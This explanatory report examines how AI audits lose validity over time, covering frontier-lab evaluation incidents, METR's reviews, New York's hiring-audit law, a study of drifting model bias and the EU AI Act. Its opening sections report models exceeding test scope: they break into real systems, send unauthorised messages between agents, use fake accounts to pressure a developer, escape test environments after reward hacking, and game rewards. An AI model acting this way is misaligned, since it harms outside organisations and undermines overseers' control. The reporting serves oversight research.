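OpenAI also found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Someone who tested an early checkpoint would have seen less of this behaviour, so the static-artifact assumption would have been wrong even within a single training run.

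OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed. Claude had been told that the test machines could not reach the internet, but they could, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular.

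Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who made 1,000 of them would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an intrusion. But the risk varied widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both rates come from tests of Claude models, but neither is much help in estimating the risk in the other setting.

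In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise, as its instructions had led it to expect. The three models involved reacted differently to evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic saw a hint of progress in this but cautioned that three incidents are not an experiment. AISI and Anthropic also found Mythos 5 more aggressive than newer models, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the cause. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been better at noticing the test. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, better behaviour in a test is weak evidence of better behaviour outside one.

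Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September, from a set of transcripts that the company's first search, in July, had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the fourth incident, which dated from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a test. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about this in March, when METR was reassured by the model's uneventful weeks in public use. The early version ran without the released model's safeguards and in a faulty test environment, so METR's observation was still correct, but it applied only to public use.

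OpenAI (2026) also disclosed, on 4 August, that two outside testers had seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. Meta reported that a model in development had hacked a third party because of a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its research systems, so that one breach should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Before the incident, its monitoring concentrated on training runs and on models that its staff were using, and did not cover many tests. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of an important boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes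 that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week pause OpenAI's first over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar oversight. The company had spent the spring strengthening its defences, but it writes that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outsiders. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment. Outside testers must now keep their tests off the internet by default, confirm that each task has a solution, and watch runs as they happen. They must also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than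 tell it that no internet is available.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. By 31 August, it counted two alignment problems alongside the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The second account probably deserves more weight, since Anthropic had had longer to investigate and the revision reflected worse on the company.

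It also ran an experiment on where such behaviour comes from. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass, or had passed, by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, so a safety result for that earlier checkpoint would have been badly wrong about the later one.

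Developers can act on this if they monitor models during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A test before release could also have found the behavior, but undoing it then might have set training back by much more than three days.

All this makes the third of the six claims, that the test comes before deployment, a better criticism of frontier evaluations than of the best-known bias audits. Those audits examined products already in use, and Buolamwini and Gebru harmed nobody by sending photographs to a face-analysis service. A hacking test gives a capable agent a reason to attack computer systems, so the test itself can cause harm. Companies still need to test, because otherwise they would learn about the ability only after customers had discovered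 it. But the safeguards have to be ready before the test, when nobody yet knows how strong they need to be.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that only its staff use, which a test before release might miss. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Among other limitations, it lists that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

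On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

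The conclusion is reassuring, but much less so because it rests on the model's limited ability. Good safeguards might protect against the next model as well, whereas a finding based on limited ability lapses as soon as a more able model arrives, and one already had. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the risk report covers models up to 15 July, before Claude Opus 5. METR's review came 97 days after that cutoff.

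METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, with far more access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This warning came almost four months late, and only as a possibility, which made it much less useful.

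The October review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account in any case, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to answer, but the points about staffing and social ties are less convincing because METR's findings were not flattering.

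Gyges was responding to a promise made in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could assess how the company trains models as well as the finished models. Whether or not the evaluators were independent, this access would deal with part of the timing problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, but only between 16 February and 16 March, a period that ended eight weeks before the first message between OpenAI's agents.

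### Rechecking each claim as often as its subject changes

Brundage and colleagues had proposed a more general remedy in January 2026. They argued that auditors should check each of a company's safety claims on its own schedule, because the things those claims describe change at different speeds.

| What the claim depends on | When auditors should check it |
|---|---|
| How the company is run, such as its safety culture and its process for approving releases | Every six or twelve months |
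| Events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident | When the event happens |
| Behaviour through the API, settings and how people use the product | All the time, with automatic monitoring |

Every certificate would state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until it was reviewed. Airlines and other aviation businesses must already seek an amended approval when they change in ways that break the terms of their existing one.

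Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors trust much of what the company tells them. At the second, which takes months and might cost $1 million or more, they also check that the model they examined is the one in use. That check would have caught the difference between the two versions of GPT-4. At the third, auditors stay for years and certificates lapse automatically after material changes. Only the lowest level was achievable in January, but Brundage and colleagues thought the third might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

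The plan fits the events of 2026 fairly well. A review triggered by the training run in May might have found the agents' messages before July, if the auditors had access to internal research models and somebody told them what the OpenAI team had seen. The plan also abandons the static-artifact assumption entirely, because a certificate that includes the conditions under which it holds is a claim about one configuration at one date.

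The plan does not define a material change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is "not yet consensus on what should trigger re-certification", including how large a gain in ability would be enough. Accountants have rough thresholds for how large an error in a company's books must be to matter, but nobody has set similar thresholds for changes in a model's abilities, and doing so is harder than it looks.

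Suppose auditors must return whenever a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by 5 percentage points. As with the staged release of GPT-2, a series of small gains could go unaudited if the auditors compared each version only with the one before. They would have to compare it with the last version they certified, so that two 3-point gains would trigger a new audit. Chance alone could also trigger one. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the score of a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. An unchanged model would therefore appear to gain 5 points or more about a quarter of the time. More tasks would reduce the false alarms, but the hardest and most relevant tasks are also the most expensive to write.

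In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe that most AI testing still happens before deployment and away from real users. They propose a statistical approach in which auditors state a desired property as a limit, then keep estimating the risk that the system in use has broken it, allowing for noisy and missing data. This would help with false alarms, but it works best where someone has already specified the limit. They note that fairness has such specifications, like the four-fifths rule, while safety is much less well defined.

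For a general-purpose model, the auditors would also have to decide which abilities to monitor. A trigger tied only to hacking scores would not prompt a new audit if the model got better at biology or at exchanging messages with copies of itself.

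## How long does a bias audit of a language model stay valid?

Frontier auditors have yet to agree which changes to a model should trigger a new audit. New York City's much simpler rule for hiring software lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. That may be reasonable for a tool that its maker seldom changes. But organisations increasingly use language models run by another company to make decisions about people, and that company can change or withdraw a model without asking them or their auditors.

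### What New York's law requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that uses machine learning or similar methods to assess candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York applies the same limit to continued use.

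The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor, and must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The employer then publishes a summary and tells candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. This law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

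The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for getting the audit. When a vendor builds its product on another company's language model, the employer has to answer for a model that its vendor's supplier controls. DCWP tells employers to get an audit every year but doesn't list any event, such as a new version of the tool, that would require one sooner.

The evidence can also be older than the audit. Auditors normally use records of the tool's past decisions. If those records cover the 12 months before the audit, they will be between one and two years old on the last day the employer can rely on the audit.

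### How well the law has worked

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. This does not show that the others broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software substantially assists a decision, so two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. An employer might also have commissioned an audit and kept a bad result off its website. Outsiders therefore can't count the employers that don't comply, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

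*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports.

In the students' sample, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above the usual four-fifths standard, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below it. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the students' sample.

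Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, for a ratio of 0.60. If all 50 were women and it selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind and found that for 70% of the reported ratios, the true ratio could have been below 0.80. They acknowledged that the missing applicants were unlikely to come from a single group.

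Some auditors used invented applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real ones. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the result may never have reflected the tool's behavior.

Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, so they could not have shown any change since then. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result. The reports also lacked version numbers or other details showing whether the tool had changed. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had improved the software or the auditor had chosen different data.

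The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called two years of the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city had found one problem in its review of published audits from 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

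The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more money and staff, though its examples mostly concerned pricing and subscriptions. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but each would still be valid for a year even if the model changed.

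### One model, tested a year apart

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit still describes a language model after a year. Each model acted as a venture capital investor. It received a pitch for a new company and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros.

Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founder changed. Facchini used 36 names, each suggesting a man or a woman from one of six origins. He paired them with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls in a run.

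Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. Five weeks later, Facchini tested six models again, on the original pitch and five new ones. The three rounds took 248,400 calls and covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. Mistral had retired its model on 31 May 2026, and Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service through which Facchini had used it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which included the version date.

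Facchini measured each preference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. In 2026, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly picked founder from the elite group would have received more than a randomly picked founder from the other group about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

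The table gives d for all nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1. Name effects are relative to white American names, and country effects are relative to American universities.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
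| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latin American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences this large would occur in about one in 200 comparisons. The prompts were identical character for character, so their wording cannot explain the result.

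The evidence for any one effect is much weaker. Testing nine independent effects at the usual 5% level gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so Facchini corrected for the number of tests. If each call is treated as separate evidence, the fall in the elite premium remains significant after this correction (p = 0.029). But a model may treat a particular name oddly every time, and there were only 36 names. When Facchini analysed the results by name, the corrected p for the elite premium was 0.585, and none of the nine changes was significant. This analysis is conservative for education, since every name appeared with both kinds of university, but the size of the fall remains uncertain.

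Facchini's software did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. Facchini claims only that the answers changed. OpenAI may have changed how it ran GPT-4.1, or it may have served a different model under the same name.

How much this matters depends on what a fund concluded from the first audit. If it concluded in 2025 that GPT-4.1 favoured elite graduates, it would still have been right in 2026, and Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in that premium. The conclusion that the model favoured French names would probably have been wrong by then.

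Other researchers had seen language models change faster than this. Facchini cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. They found large differences between the two months in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and nobody outside OpenAI knew when or how the company had updated the models. But another team tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases that affect managers' decisions and got largely the same answers from an early version and a late one.

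### How a bias can outlast the evidence for it

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the replacement, which the old audit does not cover. Facchini therefore compared each original model with its successor and added one model from Anthropic. The table shows d for the elite premium.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 (GPT-4.1) | 0.34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.17 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
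| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Large 2411) | 0.51 (Large 2512) | 0.57 (Large 2512) |
| Anthropic | not tested | 0.71 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.88 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on ten models, including the two later tests of GPT-4.1. In October, Facchini tested six models on six business pitches, from language learning to climate technology, and the premium passed the strict test in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

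Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, probably because their developers train them on similar data about investors who valued elite degrees. Each audit measures one model on one date. If the provider replaces that model, the preference for elite graduates will probably continue, but the old audit won't show how strong it is or what form it takes.

From DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro, the advantage of founders from elite universities shrank in the amount they received but grew in how often they were funded. Among funded founders, those from elite universities received €30,435 more than the others from V3.1 and €9,403 more from V4 Pro. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have reported a large improvement. But the gap in how often the two groups got any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33. V4 Pro funded about 91% of founders from elite universities, up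 from 62% with V3.1, while the rate for the others barely changed, at about 57%.

Facchini compares this with a study of ride-sharing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see in a passenger's request, researchers no longer found the discrimination that others had documented at the request stage. They found it instead in rides that drivers cancelled after accepting them.

A change in d can mislead too. For Mistral, d more than doubled even though the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, because the new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

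Ordinary variation may also explain some of the differences. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium was 0.27 in the first half of its run and 0.42 in the second, so Facchini treats its later fall to 0.17 as instability. The rise in Claude Fable 5.1's premium passed the strict test, but each model's test was repeated only once, so Facchini could not say whether the change was lasting. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing models from the effect of anything else that happened that year.

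The theory needs to be tested on new data, because Facchini developed it and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the data from both Septembers. Facchini formed only the hypothesis about different pitches before collecting the data for it. The study also covers only one simulated task. Facchini does not argue that preferring an elite degree is unfair; the degree was useful because its effect was large enough to track.

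### How much warning providers give

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider removes the model or replaces it with another under the same name. Customers are usually more likely to notice product drift, because providers tend to publish a date for it.

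In October 2026, Facchini read the public documents of the five providers and Together AI to see how much notice they promised customers before retiring a generally available model. The answers ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months, but each gave three months for a model in the study. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

Google announced on 8 October that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so a company that missed the announcement could have kept citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

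Several providers offer fixed versions, but these can still vary. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's answers. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will not change, but the promise doesn't cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. None of the documents records a change that would explain what happened to GPT-4.1.

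Facchini was the only person to classify these passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms. A company that runs a model on its own computers avoids most of the problem because it decides when to replace the model.

### A hiring process that changed without a new model

Controlling the model does not keep an audit valid if the people around it change. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Staff turned an employer's requirements into search terms, ran the search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and chose a shortlist from the results.

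The gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to below 1.3 by 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record that anybody had retrained the software or deliberately tried to close the gap.

The share of all candidates who reached a shortlist also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. Halving everyone's chances would by itself halve the gap, to about 3.3 points. The gap fell further than that, which suggests that women's chances improved relative to men's. If there were equal numbers of male and female candidates, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, and the agency would have gone from failing the four-fifths standard to passing it. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the process had become fairer or a different mix of people had applied.

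The totals for the whole period hid other differences. Women's impact ratio for reaching a shortlist was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries, even though women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the records, either because the agency never reached them or because somebody had removed them from the data.

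The agency could not see how TalentClue ranked candidates, and it kept no record of the search terms its staff used. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the software's effect from the staff's. In New York, an auditor who found a similar change in a hiring tool's results would have the same problem unless the employer had kept better records.

### Retesting by date or after each change

These cases call for different kinds of retesting. The table shows how soon each method would probably have caught three of the changes.

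| | Google replaces a model | GPT-4.1's answers change | Barcelona's gender gap narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit once a year | Within a year | Within a year | Within a year |
| Audit after each announced change | At once | Never | Never |
| Run a fixed test on the model often | Soon | Soon, if the test is large enough | Never |
| Monitor real decisions continuously | Only if the results shift | Only if the results shift | As it happens |

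Anyone can check the date of a yearly audit. New York's enforcers missed most of the possible problems in the audits they read, so they would probably struggle to judge whether a vendor's update was large enough to need a new audit. But a model can change between yearly audits. If a provider is equally likely to change it on any day of the year, the outdated audit will remain in force for another six months on average.

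Facchini proposes that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, that providers should have to announce such changes, and that every answer should include the exact model version that produced it. These rules would have dealt with Google's substitution, but they might not catch smaller changes in how a provider runs a model. The reported version of Claude Fable 5.1 was the same in September and October, yet its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

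Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class. Such an audit could show that a preference for elite graduates is likely to continue, which is useful to know before buying any of the models. But it could not supply the figures New York requires, because the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the models.

Continuous auditing avoids these gaps, but it needs many model calls to detect small changes. With 5,400 calls, Facchini could reliably detect a change of 0.10 in the education effect and of about 0.17 in the effect of a founder's origin. With a tenth as many calls, the smallest detectable change in the education effect would be about 0.32, and the test would probably miss all the changes in that effect in GPT-4.1. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An employer that checked nine effects every week at the 5% level would run 468 tests a year and could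 expect about 23 alarms from a model that had not changed.

A small employer that monitors its real decisions may also see too few applicants in a year to distinguish a new bias from chance. The organisation that uses the tool would usually do the monitoring, and it may not want to find a problem. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends monitoring alongside independent audits, as a source of evidence for them. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an auditing company, and so has an interest in more audits, but the Barcelona figures support the recommendation.

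For a hiring tool built on a language model, it is probably sensible to keep the one-year limit as a maximum and have the audit expire early if a change of model is announced. An employer could repeat a smaller fixed test every month or so to decide whether to pay for a full audit earlier. None of this will work unless the published audit identifies the exact model and the dates of the data, which most readers of New York's audits still cannot find out.

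## How has European law moved from fixed products to general-purpose models?

Under New York's law, a bias audit expires after a year, whether or not the tool has changed. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed a different rule for AI products. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* would have required the maker of a high-risk product to assess it before selling it and again after any important change, with no yearly deadline. But the rules depended on the product's stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The EU added separate rules for such models before adopting the law, known as the AI Act, in 2024.

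### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission modelled its AI Act proposal on EU product-safety law, which covers machinery, toys and medical devices. A system's risk class depended on its "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For example, software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

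Before selling a high-risk system, providers would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the law's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers could carry out the assessment themselves. After the sale, they would have to monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

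A provider would need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which meant a change after sale that affected the system's compliance with the requirements or altered its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants. If it starts selling the same tool to banks for ranking borrowers, the purpose has changed. If an update makes the rankings less accurate, the tool may no longer comply. But if the language model inside the tool becomes able to write attacks on computer networks, the change may meet neither condition, because the rankings may be as accurate as before and the company still sells the tool for hiring.

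The proposal's definition of performance has the same gap. Performance is "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so an ability outside that purpose doesn't count. This definition is a legal version of the fourth of the six claims, that the task is known in advance.

The proposal was much less static in other respects:

| Provision | How it treats change |
|---|---|
| Risk class | Fixed unless the purpose changes or the Commission extends the list of high-risk uses |
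| Certificate from an outside assessor, where the law requires one | Valid for up to five years, though the assessor can withdraw it |
| Substantial modification | Requires a new assessment |
| System that keeps learning after sale | Needs no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one |
| Risk management | Continues throughout the system's life and covers foreseeable misuse |
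| Monitoring after sale | Feeds new evidence into risk management |

The Commission's rule for systems that keep learning accounted only for changes a provider could describe in advance. For example, a provider could describe how a hiring tool would adjust to new applications, and an assessor could check the plan. Nobody can describe an emergent ability in advance, because by definition earlier results did not predict it.

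The final Act kept this approach. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system that changes in a way that may affect its compliance counts as a new AI system and needs a new assessment. The law can therefore still treat each product as fixed. This works if somebody notices the change, but a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model may not know when that model changes.

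### How the EU added rules for general-purpose models

Under the 2021 proposal, a company that trained a language model could have stated its purpose as producing text, which was not on the high-risk list. A second company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to show that the tool met the requirements for high-risk systems, possibly without seeing the training data. A flaw in the model might also have affected thousands of other products, and each provider would have had to find it separately. The Commission could have added uses to the list, but only within the eight areas it already covered.

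The EU was already discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Critics sometimes claim that the release took it by surprise, which Uuk disputes. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group where Uuk works, was among those who told the Commission in August 2021 that its draft law did not deal with general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. France continued this work in 2022, and by the end of the year the member states had agreed to put some duties on providers of general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered system for foundation models. Parliament and the Council agreed on a final version that December.

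Uuk helped shape these rules and has an interest in defending them, but the dates support the argument, since Slovenia acted a year before ChatGPT came out. The critics are still right about the first draft, which the Commission wrote almost a year after OpenAI had described GPT-3's ability to take on new tasks from a prompt.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, its rules for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

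Broadly, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant effect on the EU market. Its provider must also evaluate it, test how it responds to deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. The recital explaining this category, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, says that a model's full capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". The EU's lawmakers had therefore rejected the idea that one test before release is enough to describe a general-purpose model.

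### What 10²⁵ operations can indicate

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Companies commonly estimate this figure as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights falls just under the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 9 × 10²⁴ operations) and just over it if trained on 17 trillion (1.02 × 10²⁵), though the extra text would probably make little difference to what the model can do. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold.

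The number has advantages as a trigger. A company can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Poor elicitation cannot lower it, nor can a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. It is also a reasonable sign that a company has spent enough to build a model near the frontier.

But the count of training computation does not measure any particular ability. Two models on the same side of the threshold can differ greatly in biology or hacking, and the count leaves out the tools and computation that people give a model when they use it. Further training can greatly improve a model's results while adding almost nothing to the count.

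The threshold also counts raw computation without adjusting for algorithmic improvements, so models below it will come to match ones that used to need 10²⁵ operations. That is a reason to lower it. But the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and as companies spend more on training, models well behind the frontier will also pass 10²⁵, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The Commission can change the number, but it would have to decide whether to track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models.

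Reaching the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model has reached it, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts, using evidence such as test results and the model's reach in the market. These exceptions let evidence about a model's ability override the count.

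### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the law until formal technical standards exist. More than twenty providers signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

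According to Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cybersecurity incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Unlike a substantial modification, an incident can prompt reassessment of a model whose weights have not changed, by showing that the first evaluation was wrong. Evaluation also has to happen earlier, before an incident occurs. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

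Uuk acknowledges the objection that a voluntary code may be too weak for this job. The Code's advantage is speed, because the EU can revise it without reopening the Act, which took more than three years to get from proposal to law.

### What the EU can enforce now

For the first year, nobody could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that blocking an evaluation is enough to incur a fine. These powers give the AI Office a way to overcome the lack of access that limited earlier outside auditors. Before they took effect, the EU spent months asking Anthropic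 for access to its Mythos model, which the company granted in June.

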